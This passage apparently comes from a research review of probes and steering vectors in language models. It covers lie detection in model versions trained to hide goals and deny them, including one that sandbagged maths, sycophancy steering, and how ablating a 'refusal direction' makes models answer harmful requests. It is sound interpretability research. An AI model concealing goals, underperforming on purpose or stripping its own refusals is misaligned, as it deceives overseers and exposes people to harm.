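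They then tested lies that nobody could identify from the conversation alone. One experiment used eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B that had learned to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. Seven came from earlier work by other researchers, and they trained the eighth themselves. The same denial can be a lie from one version and honest from another, so its wording doesn't show whether it is a lie. In one comparison of such denials, the probe had an AUROC of .995. The researchers also tested each version on denials of its own goal and of goals it didn't have. The AUROC was between .904 and .997 for five versions, .81 and .83 for two that concealed a user's gender, and .63 for one that had learned to do badly at mathematics on purpose.

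Such a score also depends heavily on the persona. The eighth version secretly steered business customers towards a fictional cloud provider but behaved normally with users on the free tier. When it denied having this goal to business customers, the probe detected the denials with an AUROC of .997. For the same kind of denial to free users, the AUROC was .75, and the probe caught only 2% of the denials at a threshold with 2% false alarms. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues suggest that the free-tier persona may not "believe" that it has the goal. If so, a probe can find only what the active persona represents as false, and an audit that prompts the wrong persona would miss the lie.

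The main rival explanation is again likelihood. As a baseline, the researchers asked the model whether it had responded truthfully and measured the probability of an admission relative to a denial. This self-report had a median AUROC of .913 across the eight versions, compared with .908 for the probe. Even though the model's text denies its goal, its probabilities for the follow-up answer still distinguish lies from honest denials. The probe could therefore be detecting which answer the model is likely to give next. That would still be useful for detecting lies, but it wouldn't show that the probe had found anything not already in the model's output probabilities.

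A second experiment used politically sensitive questions that models developed in China often answer falsely. In all but the smallest of six models, every type of probe had an AUROC of at least .98. The test used only answers that a judge model rated as clearly truthful or clearly deceptive, which makes the task easier. Official phrasing might also help to identify the false answers, and training a classifier on the text of the answers would measure how much it helps.

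Linear probes did as well as the others on the political questions, but not in a third experiment. The researchers chose exam questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then added a hint that pressed it to change its answer. They compared honest and deceptive answers to the same hinted question. Two non-linear probes, a small transformer and a probe that used how activations vary together across tokens, consistently did better than the linear one.

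However, these two probes also read many tokens and combine several layers, while the linear probe reads one token. A simple neural network that read the same token as the linear probe also did worse than they did. Their advantage therefore seems to come at least partly from reading more of the conversation, and it doesn't show that the model represents lying non-linearly. The hint may also make the test easier than it looks, because a probe could compare the answer with the hint without detecting what the model believes.

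### Detecting deception and causing it

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared the two kinds of deception in Llama-3.1-70B. For instructed deception, the prompt told the model to lie. For spontaneous deception, it gave the model a motive, and a judge model labelled the responses. These are the results for linear probes at layer 35:

| Training data | Test data | AUROC |
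|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous responses | Spontaneous responses | .981 |
| Spontaneous responses | Instructed responses | .999 |
| Last token of instructed prompts | Spontaneous responses | .918 |
| Last token of spontaneous prompts | Last token of spontaneous prompts | .604 |

The last token of the prompt comes after the whole scenario but before the response, so a probe there can use only information from the prompt. Its score of .604 suggests that the prompt reveals little about the label, so differences between the scenarios can't explain most of the .981 on the responses. In the instructed data, however, the prompt determines the label, so a score near 1 is weak evidence that the probe detects deception.

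Luikham's .918 is much higher than the .53 to .72 that Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues found for spontaneous lies, but it comes from the combination of token positions that transferred best. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues also had to distinguish each lie from an honest response to the same scenario, which is harder when both responses disclose much the same facts.

Luikham also used differences in means for steering. The best steering directions came from the last token of the prompt, where the probe for spontaneous deception performed close to chance. Adding the direction from spontaneous prompts raised the average fabrication rating from 6.2 to 45.9 on a scale of 0 to 100. The direction from instructed prompts raised it to 84.8, although probes trained on spontaneous deception transferred better.

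Subtracting the directions had the opposite effect. In scenarios where the model had fabricated something, subtracting the instructed direction made 97% of responses honest, and subtracting the spontaneous direction made 86% honest. Random directions of the same size made 35% honest, so some of the effect comes simply from disturbing the model. The difference from random directions was large, though the number of scenarios was small.

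Timing may explain the gap. Steering the model just before it responds can influence whether it lies, even if the activations there don't yet differ reliably between responses that will be lies and those that won't. Once the lie is in the text, it is easier to detect. The comparison isn't exact, because the steering directions came from layers 19 to 32 and the probe results from layer 35. At the response tokens, the instructed and spontaneous directions had cosines of .52 for fabrication and .44 for omission, against a chance level of .011. At the last token of the prompt, where the directions steered best, the cosines were only .05 and .01.

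## Evidence from steering a model along a direction

Steering tests whether a direction affects what the model does, which an accurate probe doesn't show. It compares a run in which the activations are pushed along the direction with a run in which they aren't. Nothing else differs, so the push must have caused any change in the output. But that change doesn't show that the direction represents a concept such as honesty or sycophancy. Any push of that size might have had the same effect, or the model may already have been close to giving the new answer. The push may also have moved the activations into a region they never reach in normal use.

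### Random pushes of the same size

The obvious control is to steer with random directions of the same length. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, did this for sycophancy in Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B. Each of their questions states the user's opinion on a philosophical issue and offers two answers, one of which matches it. They scored the model's preference with this formula:

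sycophancy score = log(probability of the matching answer) − log(probability of the other answer)

They steered with a difference in means built from sycophantic and honest answers, and with vectors for three roles: a skeptic, a judge and a devil's advocate. Other researchers had made the role vectors for general use, without any data on sycophancy. All four vectors lowered the score in both models, but so, on average, did ten random ones. The table compares the random vectors with the role vectors:

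| Model | Average change from random vectors | Standard deviation among them | Role vectors beyond the random average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | −0.15 | 0.15 | 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations |
| Qwen 3 32B | −0.76 | 0.91 | 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations |

The role vectors clearly beat chance in Gemma. In Qwen, if the random vectors' effects follow a bell curve, about one random vector in six would do at least as well as the weakest role vector. The vector built for sycophancy did not beat chance by more than the role vectors did. Qwen may be more sensitive to steering because it sided with the user on 84% of questions without steering, compared with 59.7% for Gemma. Steering that only made the models' choices more random would move both figures closer to 50%, which would look like a large reduction in sycophancy in Qwen.

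The role vectors were also nearly perpendicular to the vector built for sycophancy, with absolute cosines below 0.17. Yet they reduced sycophancy 68% as much as that vector did in Gemma and 98% as much in Qwen. Many directions can therefore reduce sycophancy, so this effect doesn't single out one of them as the model's sycophancy direction.

Random directions can also change answers to individual prompts. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) reports a control in which a judge model rated sycophancy from 0 to 100 on 20 prompts. Averaged over three random directions, the ratings shifted by +4.0, −3.6 and +1.0 points in three tests, all within two standard errors of zero. But in the first test the rating rose on nine prompts and fell on four, so a researcher could easily pick out a few convincing examples.

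In *From Geometry to Behavior*, Xu (2026) found a clearer difference with a vector for explaining things by analogy. In Gemma-2-9B, this vector raised the overall rating of the model's explanations to 3.94 out of 5, while random vectors of the same length left it at about 3.22.

A random direction had a much larger effect in a study of story writing by Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*. They trained a probe to predict whether the next event in a story would change the relations between characters, then steered OLMo-3.1-32B along the probe's direction while it wrote. Another language model labelled the events in 100 stories per condition. These are the changes in the share of social events, in percentage points:

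| Push | Strength 16 | Strength 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the probe direction | +17.13 | +26.07 |
| Subtracting the probe direction | −24.36 | −32.70 |
| Adding a random direction | −6.58 | −7.81 |
| Adding the probe direction, compared with random | +23.70 | +33.88 |
| Subtracting the probe direction, compared with random | −17.78 | −24.88 |

The probe direction had a larger effect than the random one both ways, so the size of the push can't explain the result. But comparing only with unsteered stories would have overstated the probe direction's effect, because the random push produced about a quarter of the same reduction. Jung and colleagues tested only one random direction, so their results can't show how much the effects of random directions vary. Kelkar and colleagues found that these effects vary a great deal in Qwen.

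### Pushing the other way

Linzen's ADD-OPPOSITE solver often found the right plural even when the offset was reversed. The equivalent test for steering is to subtract the direction and check whether the behaviour moves the other way.

Let E₊ be the change in the behaviour after adding the direction, and E₋ the change after subtracting it. Simple arithmetic separates the part of the effect that depends on the sign from the part that doesn't:

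sign-dependent part = (E₊ − E₋) / 2

common part = (E₊ + E₋) / 2

The table applies this to the story experiment and to two free-text tests from *How Far Can You Steer?*, in which a judge model rated sycophancy and hallucination:

| Behaviour | E₊ | E₋ | Sign-dependent part | Common part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social events, OLMo, strength 16 | +17.13 | −24.36 | 20.7 | −3.6 |
| Social events, Gemma 4 31B, strength 8 | −11.68 | −13.88 | 1.1 | −12.8 |
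| Sycophancy | +0.48 | −0.94 | 0.71 | −0.23 |
| Hallucination | +0.22 | +0.22 | 0 | 0.22 |

The sycophancy vector passes the test because adding and subtracting it had opposite effects. The sycophancy rating was 1.35 with the vector subtracted, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with it added. The hallucination vector fails because steering in either direction made the model hallucinate slightly more, which is what we would expect if steering simply made the model less reliable.

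The result for Gemma 4 shows why a random control isn't enough. At strength 8, the annotating model labeled 22 of 30 stories as degenerate when Jung and colleagues added the probe direction, and 29 of 30 when they subtracted it. It labeled none of the stories steered with the random direction as degenerate. If they had tried only subtraction and compared it with random steering, they might have concluded that the probe direction controls social events in Gemma, when in fact degenerate stories contain fewer events of any kind.

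But passing the opposite-direction test isn't strong evidence that a direction is meaningful. For a small push, the output changes roughly in proportion to the push's strength, so reversing almost any direction reverses its effect. A random direction that happens to raise sycophancy by 2 points when added would lower it by about 2 when subtracted. The test is useful for detecting disruption, but a comparison with many random directions is needed to tell whether the sign-dependent part of the effect is unusually large. Jung and colleagues added their random direction but didn't subtract it, so it's unclear whether its effect of −6.58 was disruption or would have reversed.

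Researchers should also fix the expected sign in advance. Kelkar and colleagues found that vectors for a scientist and a contrarian reduced sycophancy in Gemma when added and in Qwen when subtracted. A researcher who accepts either sign has two chances of success with every vector. Vectors for agreeable roles also didn't work as opposites of the critical ones. In Gemma, steering towards a peacekeeper, a pacifist and a collaborator raised the sycophancy score by only 0.031 on average.

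### Scores that compare only two answers

The sycophancy score used by Kelkar and colleagues depends only on the relative probability of two answers. This can have the same effect as input-word exclusion, because the score ignores the reply that the model would usually give. Suppose a user states an opinion and asks whether the model shares it, and steering changes the probabilities as follows:

| Reply | Before steering | After steering |
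|---|---|---|
| "I agree" | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| "I disagree" | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| "There are good arguments on both sides" | 0.91 | 0.97 |

The model would almost always have given the third reply, both before and after steering, and steering reduced the probability of "I disagree" from 0.03 to 0.02. Yet the score goes from log(0.06/0.03), or 0.69, to log(0.01/0.02), or −0.69, which wrongly indicates that steering turned a sycophantic model into one that disagrees.

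Multiple-choice prompts reduce this problem. For example, those in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* end with "Answer: (", which makes a letter the natural next token. The prompt format itself restricts the likely answers, but the test covers only one token. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) points out that steering in real use has to hold for a whole response.

Counting changed answers creates another problem, because a weak push is enough to change the answer when two options are almost equally likely. The average random vector in Gemma lowered the sycophancy score by 0.15, which would flip any answer where the model gave the user's opinion a probability between 50% and about 54%. The vector from the answer-mass experiments favoured whichever answer was already more likely, so it could also look effective for reasons unrelated to truth.

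Results from tests with a fixed set of answers don't always carry over to free text. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) reports that steering changed answers to forced-choice personality questions but had little visible effect on open-ended replies. The effect may have been too subtle to see, or the scenario in the prompt may have overridden it. Gao and colleagues also found that multiple-choice and open-ended tests can lead to different conclusions. They had judges rate 918 free-text responses produced with published vectors for sycophancy, hallucination and refusal.

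Steering can also change a model's written reply without changing its choice between fixed answers. In one of Kelkar and colleagues' examples, the user, writing as John Locke, argues for empiricism. Unsteered, Gemma flattered the user and agreed. With the skeptic vector, it wrote that it "must respectfully disagree", but its choice between the two fixed answers did not change.

However, *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) reports that on most datasets the difference in means was the best of the methods tested, in both multiple choice and free text. The ranking of methods therefore seems to carry over between these formats better than the effect on a particular behaviour does.

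### AxBench and simple baselines

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, ran a large comparison of steering methods in free text. They tested 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The steered models followed ordinary instructions, and a judge model rated from 0 to 2 how well each response included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

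score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

If any rating is 0, the score is 0. A vector therefore can't score well by making the model repeat the name of a bridge. Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half, so the scores don't benefit from tuning on the test. The same methods also had to detect the concepts in text:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
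|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model in a prompt | .929 | .894 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained both to detect and to steer | .938 | .543 |
| Difference in means | .942 | .239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | .695 | .165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, with the best detecting feature | .917 | .157 |
| Linear probe | .940 | .098 |
| Counting words in the text | .914 | not applicable |

Asking the model for the concept worked far better than adding any of the directions. The difference in means and the linear probe detected concepts equally well, but the difference in means was more than twice as effective for steering. Choosing the sparse autoencoder feature that best detected a concept greatly improved detection but did not improve steering.

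The detection scores deserve caution, since a classifier that only counted words reached .914. It may have done so well partly because of how Wu and colleagues built the data. GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts that contained a concept, while the model under study wrote the texts without one, so the two sets could differ in style as well as content. The test set also included harder negative examples, which GPT-4o-mini wrote around related words.

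A low steering score doesn't show that a model lacks a direction for a concept. ReFT-r1, which also uses a single direction for each concept, scored more than twice as high as the difference-in-means method. But ReFT-r1 is trained to find directions that make the desired text more likely, whether or not the model normally uses them. AxBench mostly covers topics and types of text rather than traits such as honesty, so the exact scores may not apply to traits.

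### Vectors that work on average but fail on individual inputs

An average effect can hide many failures. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* covers 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behaviour, tested on Llama-2-7B-Chat. One question offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week, and a vector for short-sightedness should make the model favour the 10 dollars. For each input, the effect is the change in the difference between two logits, the raw scores from which the model computes its probabilities:

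effect = (logit of matching answer − logit of other answer, steered) − (the same difference, unsteered)

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compares vectors built from seven kinds of training prompt. All seven raised the average score, but 29 to 43% of the inputs were "anti-steerable", meaning that steering had the opposite of the intended effect on them. In the six datasets that were hardest to steer, about half of the inputs were anti-steerable, as one would expect from a direction unrelated to the behaviour.

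If the effects follow a bell curve, these percentages mean that the average effect was only about 0.2 to 0.6 times the standard deviation across inputs. An average of that size is convincing over 500 questions, but it is of little use for predicting the effect on any one of them.

One cause is that a vector can also push the model towards a particular letter. Suppose a vector adds 1 to the score of the short-sighted answer and 2 to the score of the letter A, whatever A stands for. When the short-sighted answer is A, its score relative to the other answer rises by 3. When it is B, its relative score falls by 1. If each arrangement is equally common, the average effect is +1, but half of the inputs move the wrong way. In earlier work reviewed in the thesis on these datasets, Tan and others attributed part of the unreliability to such preferences for particular answer tokens, even when the training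 data were balanced.

The letters are only part of the explanation. In the thesis, steering was less reliable when the activations for matching and non-matching answers overlapped along the steering direction. Tan and others also found that behaviours that were hard to steer in one model tended to be hard to steer in another. This suggests that some behaviours, at least as these questions define them, don't correspond to one consistent direction.

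The effects of steering also vary between models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman et al., 2025) tested three methods on up to 36 models, while the original studies had used only a handful. Many models showed no improvement, and some got worse. This is only indirect evidence about directions for traits, because the methods aimed at factual accuracy and simple tasks, such as giving antonyms, and one of them adds no vector to the activations. Still, it suggests that success in two or three models isn't enough to establish a general property of language models.

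### Activations outside their natural range

Even a reliable steering effect may come from activations that the model never produces on its own. Suppose activations along the steering direction average −1 without the behaviour and 1 with it. Adding the difference in means once moves every activation by 2, so an activation at −1 moves to 1, which is a normal value, but one already at 1 moves to 3. The usual practice of adding the same vector to every token therefore overshoots whenever the behaviour is already present.

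*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) measured how far several common interventions, including one based on a difference in means, move activations from their natural distribution. The altered activations differed from natural ones more than natural ones differed from each other. This difference is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but it is a problem if the intervention activates a part of the network that is normally idle, particularly when the resulting behaviour seems to confirm the researcher's hypothesis.

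For example, suppose that part of a later layer makes honest answers more likely, but only when a certain component of the activation exceeds 5. Without steering, the component stays between −2 and 2, so this part of the layer has no effect on the model's answers. Adding 8 to the component would activate that part for every input and make the model more honest. Subtracting 8 would not have this effect, and steering along random directions rarely would. The direction would therefore look like an honesty direction, even though its normal values don't affect how honest the model is.

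The strengths used in the story experiment raise this concern. Jung and colleagues measured strength in standard deviations of the activations along the probe direction, taken at the end of each story's first event. Neither direction changed the share of social events significantly at strengths 1, 2 or 4. Both did so only at 16 and 32, although both beat the random direction at 8. The activations may vary more at other points in a story, but a push of 16 standard deviations almost certainly moves them far outside their usual range. The experiment shows that the direction can control the stories, but it is much weaker evidence that OLMo uses that direction when writing normally.

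Checking that the text still makes sense catches only the worst cases. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), more than 88% of responses remained valid at steering strengths up to 2, but fewer than 68% did at strength 4. The model with the idle part would pass this check, because its honest answers would be coherent. An effect is better evidence if it already appears with pushes small enough to keep the activations within their usual range.

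### What else the push changes

Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Disentangling Steering Vectors* that a vector can contain several concepts. A small part of the vector can also produce most of the measured effect. In the experiment with reassigned letters, Gao and colleagues isolated the part of their vector that most directly affected the choice of letter. This part made up 15.4% of the vector's squared length but produced 96.3% of the vector's effect on the original letters. Xu's analogy vector made the text collapse at high strengths because it also pushed the model towards the word "Imagine". Removing that part prevented the collapse and shortened the vector by only 1 to 5%.

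For sycophancy, the main worry is that a steering vector reduces all agreement, including agreement with true statements. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* compares how much of a steering direction lies among the main directions of variation for sycophantic agreement and for factual agreement. The two shares were almost equal (a ratio of 0.94), so there is no geometric reason to expect steering to affect only sycophancy. Kelkar and colleagues tested the model's behaviour with eight true and eight false claims. Qwen gave the correct fact in all 16 cases, both without steering and when steered with the skeptic or judge vector. That is reassuring, but 16 simple claims can't rule out errors on harder ones.

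*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) offers better evidence that a direction can be specific. In its test, Gemma-3 answered a question and then either kept its answer or gave in when challenged. Steering along a truthfulness direction made the answers more accurate but hardly changed how often the model gave in. Steering along a sycophancy direction made it give in much less often and barely affected accuracy. Neither general disruption nor a single direction for good answers would be likely to produce this pattern.

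## Evidence from refusal directions

The refusal direction has the strongest causal evidence of any concept direction. Arditi and colleagues could use a direction to reduce refusals of harmful requests and cause refusals of harmless ones in all 13 chat models they tested, which came from five families and had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. But these results don't establish what the direction represents, or that no other direction would have the same effect.

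### What the two tests establish

Arditi and colleagues computed a refusal direction as the difference between a model's mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions. They ablated it to test whether refusing harmful requests depends on it, and added it to test whether it is enough to make models refuse harmless ones.

Both tests gave large effects on new prompts, 100 harmful and 100 harmless. The models wrote free text, so the results don't depend on a fixed choice between two answers. The researchers picked the most effective of many candidate directions, but they used separate prompts for this, so the selection shouldn't inflate the results.

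The evidence that refusal depends on the direction is stronger for some models than for others. On a second benchmark of 159 harmful requests, three Qwen models gave harmful answers to 78 to 84% of the requests after the direction was ablated. Under the same standard conditions, three Llama-2 models did so for only 4 to 23%, so something other than this direction still kept them from answering most of the requests.

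Ablation also affects more than refusal. Scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed, but scores on TruthfulQA fell by 1.0 to 3.5 percentage points in the largest model of each family. Arditi and colleagues point out that TruthfulQA includes questions about conspiracies and stereotypes, topics close to those that models refuse to discuss.

They also measured the direction without editing any activations. In a small Qwen model, a string that stopped the model from refusing also reduced the direction's presence to about the level seen with harmless requests, while a random string of the same length did not. This suggests that the direction matters within the normal range of activations, although the experiment covered only one model and one string.

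### Why many directions can pass both tests

A direction can be sufficient for refusal without being the only one that is. Suppose that activations have two numbers and a model refuses when their sum exceeds 2.5. Harmful requests have the activation (2, 2) and harmless ones (0, 0). The table shows the sums after ablating various directions from a harmful request, and after adding them to a harmless one with a length of 2.83, the distance between the two activations:

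| Direction | Harmful request, after ablation | Harmless request, after addition | Passes both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 4 | Yes |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 2.83 | Yes |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 2.83 | Yes |
| (1, −1) | 4 | 0 | No |

The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) both pass even though they are perpendicular, and so does every direction between them. These directions form a cone, which is the set of all sums of some basis vectors with weights of zero or more.

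In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found such cones in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. They optimised directions for their effects on refusal instead of averaging activations. All the models they tested had cones of up to five dimensions, although the weakest directions in a cone became less effective as the number of dimensions grew. Larger Qwen models supported cones with more dimensions than smaller models did.

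This rules out the idea that only one direction can control refusal, but the model's decision could still depend on a single quantity, like the sum in the example. Five perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of about 0.45 (1/√5) with a single other direction. If that much overlap is enough to change the decision, one underlying direction could produce a five-dimensional cone.

Perpendicular directions also do not always act independently. Suppose the next layer adds the first number to the second, so that (2, 2) becomes (2, 4). If we set the first number to 0 beforehand, the result is (0, 2), so the second number is 2 instead of 4. Wollschläger and colleagues found such an interaction in Gemma 2 2B. They optimised a direction perpendicular to the difference in means, and ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers.

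They therefore introduced a stricter criterion, *representational independence*. Two directions meet it if ablating one doesn't change the cosine between the other and the model's activations at any layer. They found several such directions. Each had a larger effect than random vectors, and ablating several together had a larger effect than ablating one. They concluded that several independent mechanisms produce refusal.

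The results of Wollschläger and colleagues are also consistent with several independent inputs feeding into one decision. In the example, separate parts of the model could compute the two numbers, and removing both would lower the sum more than removing one. The search may also have favoured directions with similar effects, because Wollschläger and colleagues optimised all of them towards the same target replies. They had generated the refusals and harmful answers among those replies by steering the model with the original difference in means.

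### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests that are not harmful. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, using 32 prompts to be refused and 32 harmless ones for each. The categories include help with crimes, incomplete requests, tasks the model can't perform, questions that treat the model as human, and over-refusal, which is the refusal of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

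In Gemma-2-9B, typical cosines between these directions were 0.4 to 0.6, but they varied widely:

| Directions compared | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Crime and hate speech | .92 |
| Questions with no definite answer and tasks the model can't perform | .80 |
| Crime and questions with no definite answer | .57 |
| Hate speech and questions that treat the model as human | .42 |
| Over-refusal and tasks the model can't perform | .10 |
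| Over-refusal and incomplete requests | −.06 |

When Joad and colleagues drew different prompts from the same category, the resulting directions had average cosines of about .97 to .99, so small samples don't explain the low values.

### What a cosine of 0.5 means

A cosine of 0.5 is far above chance for random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions. But activations just before a model replies vary along far fewer directions. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found that the variation in these activations in four models was equivalent to an even spread over only 9 to 15 dimensions.

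The figure for OLMo-3-7B is 14.7 dimensions. With that many dimensions, the standard deviation of a random cosine is about 0.26 (1/√14.7), so 0.5 is only 1.9 standard deviations above 0. Reblitz-Richardson estimated chance levels directly for three of the models. The 95th percentile of chance cosines was 0.41 to 0.51, whereas a typical cosine between random directions in the full space was about 0.01. Joad and colleagues also measured Gemma's activations just before the reply, so a cosine of 0.5 between their directions may not be far above chance.

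The choice of harmless prompts could also produce cosines near 0.5. For ten of the 11 categories, Joad and colleagues drew them from the same pool. Let a and c be the average activations for two kinds of refused prompt and b the average for the harmless ones, all measured from a common centre. If the three vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, then

cos(a − b, c − b) = b·b / (√2 × √2) = 0.5

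The directions for two unrelated kinds of refusal would therefore have a cosine of 0.5 because both subtract b. The two lowest values in the table both involve over-refusal, the only category with its own harmless prompts. Using different harmless prompts for each direction would show how much of the similarity comes from the shared pool.

### One trade-off, several kinds of reply

Although the 11 directions differ in angle, steering along any of them had a similar effect on how often the models refused. At the strength used for the main comparison, Gemma refused 92 to 100% of harmful requests and 93 to 100% of harmless ones. These similar rates are weak evidence for a common mechanism, because any two interventions strong enough to make a model refuse nearly everything will produce similar refusal rates.

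Weaker pushes are more informative. The direction for crime made Gemma refuse 98% of harmful requests and 66% of harmless ones. At twice the strength, the direction for questions with no definite answer made it refuse 98% and 71%, respectively. These two directions therefore have much the same trade-off, but the second needs a stronger push. Not every direction matches this closely. At the strength used for crime, the direction for professional advice also made Gemma refuse 98% of harmful requests, but it refused 82% of harmless ones.

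The replies differed more than the refusal rates, and a score that records only whether the model refused would miss these differences. Joad and colleagues used a language model to classify the reasons the steered models gave. Steered with the direction for questions that treat the model as human, Gemma cited its limits as an AI in every refusal. Asked how to steal money from an old lady, it answered that it wasn't capable of stealing. With the direction for incomplete requests, it treated the request as unclear in 76% of its replies. The differences were smaller in Llama-3-8B.

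In Gemma, ablating a direction derived from harmful requests almost eliminated refusals in several safety categories, but the model still declined 34 to 45% of the requests that were incomplete, unanswerable, beyond its abilities or addressed to it as if it were human. Arditi and colleagues' claim about harmful requests therefore doesn't extend to everything a model declines to do.

When ablation fails, however, the direction may have been poorly estimated. In a pooled test of two directions computed from different prompts in the same safety dataset, one removed about 2% of Gemma's refusals and the other about 76%. A direction's failure to transfer between categories is therefore weak evidence that refusals in those categories depend on separate mechanisms.

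### Topic and wording

The harmful and harmless prompts used to compute a refusal direction differ in topic, vocabulary and the harm that an answer could do, as well as in whether the model refuses them. The difference between their mean activations includes all of these, and successful steering doesn't show which of them produced the effect.

Joad and colleagues found that each of their 11 kinds of refusal covered many topics, and that all 11 included politics and law. They also rewrote prompts to keep the topic but invite a different kind of refusal, then computed new directions. One rewrite raised the number of replies citing the model's limits from 6 to 26 out of 50, which is good evidence that the direction depends on more than topic. Three other rewrites shifted only 4 to 7 replies towards the intended reason, which could be chance, and the last two had no such effect.

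Changing one word in a prompt can affect how often models refuse it. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, added one irrelevant word associated with harm to the end of 130 prompts. Refusal rates rose by 10 to 49 percentage points across the eight models tested. In harmless prompts that the models had wrongly refused, replacing a single word with a synonym reduced refusal by 3 to 28 points, while replacing an unimportant word changed it by at most 2.

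They then computed a direction from the words alone. They added 24 pairs of words, such as "bomb" and "garden", to each of 96 prompts and averaged the differences in activation. Adding this direction to unmodified prompts raised refusal by 4 to 39 points, while random directions of the same length raised it by at most 2. A direction can therefore increase refusal even if it comes only from differences in vocabulary.

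The direction may still represent more than vocabulary. When Zhang and colleagues added the words with the strongest effects to harmless prompts, the model treated the added word as part of the request in 98.6% of the refusals. The word may have changed how the model interpreted the request, and so how harmful the request seemed.

### Harm and refusal as separate directions

Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. When they added it while Gemma 7B processed a prompt about the benefits of yoga, the model produced a refusal that cited possible dangers of yoga. Adding the direction may have made the model represent yoga as harmful, or it may have triggered a refusal for which the model then generated a reason.

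Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harmfulness from refusal by studying harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. At the last token of the request, the activations for accepted harmful requests were closer to those for other harmful requests. At the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the formatting that marks the end of the user's turn, they were closer to those for accepted harmless requests. The activations therefore seem to reflect whether the request is harmful at the first position and whether the model will refuse at the second.

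Zhao and colleagues mention another explanation for the second result. The model may accept a harmful request because it has misclassified the request as harmless, and the activations could still reflect that classification. To test this, they computed one direction at each position and steered with each. Either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests, so this effect doesn't distinguish them.

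They then changed the question after each request to ask whether the request could cause harm, so that the model would answer "Certainly" if it judged the request harmful and "No" if it didn't. For a harmless request such as making a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

The unchanged "No" is ambiguous, because "No" is also a typical way to refuse. A harmful request gives a better test. In an example about making a bomb, the model normally answered "Certainly", and a push towards harmfulness should have reinforced that answer. Zhao and colleagues report that adding the refusal direction changed it to "No". This suggests that the refusal direction promotes words of refusal, even when they imply that the request is harmless.

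The two directions had a cosine of only about 0.1 in Llama 2. The low cosine is weaker evidence of separation than the changed answers, because the directions come from activations at different tokens, which may differ for other reasons. *HARC* (2026) builds on the separation with a training method that links the two directions to make models harder to manipulate.

Reblitz-Richardson found a related separation between refusal and moral judgement. In OLMo-3, ablating the refusal direction reduced the refusal rate from 25% to 0, while the model's score on moral judgements hardly changed (0.73 compared with 0.75). The directions for the two decisions had a cosine of 0.10, well within the range expected for unrelated directions at that token. Swapping parts of the activations between 42 pairs of matched requests suggested that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on a narrow signal of harm. But in Llama-3.1-8B,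 refusal seemed to draw on broader moral content, so this may not be true of models in general.

### How to score a refusal

Arditi and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". For harmful requests, they also used a second model to judge whether the reply was safe. The two scores can disagree:

| Reply to a harmful request | Stock phrases | Safety judge |
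|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" | Refusal | Safe |
| "That would hurt someone, so please don't" | Not a refusal | Safe |
| Meaningless text | Not a refusal | Safe |
| An apology followed by harmful advice | Refusal | Unsafe |

Arditi and colleagues found that ablating the refusal direction led to unsafe replies as well as fewer stock refusal phrases. Incoherence can't explain this result, because incoherent replies would contain fewer of those phrases but would still count as safe.

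A safety judge can't detect whether steering makes a model refuse harmless requests, because an answer and a refusal would both be safe. Wollschläger and colleagues searched replies for stock refusal phrases in this test. A better option is a judge that classifies each reply as a refusal or not, based on its full text.

Joad and colleagues compared such a judge, WildGuard, with phrase matching on replies to 450 prompts. Three of the researchers labelled the replies by hand. On the 401 replies where all three agreed, WildGuard matched their label in 96.3% of cases and phrase matching did so in 90.0%. On all 450, WildGuard matched the majority label in only 89.5%. Many of the difficult replies were partial refusals, such as one in which the model said it couldn't give specific advice on bed bugs and then offered general information.

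An error rate of 10% matters little when refusal falls from nearly 100% to nearly 0%, as it did in some of these experiments. It matters more for differences of a few percentage points, especially if steering changes how a model phrases its refusals. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) also reports that stock phrases are a less reliable way to detect refusals in models that write out their reasoning before answering.

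### The effect of filtering prompts

Some experiments use only harmful prompts that the model already refuses. *Beyond a Single Direction* did this for both the 100 prompts used to find the direction and the 100 used to test it. This makes sense for studying how refusal works, but the refusal rate then starts at 100% and can only fall.

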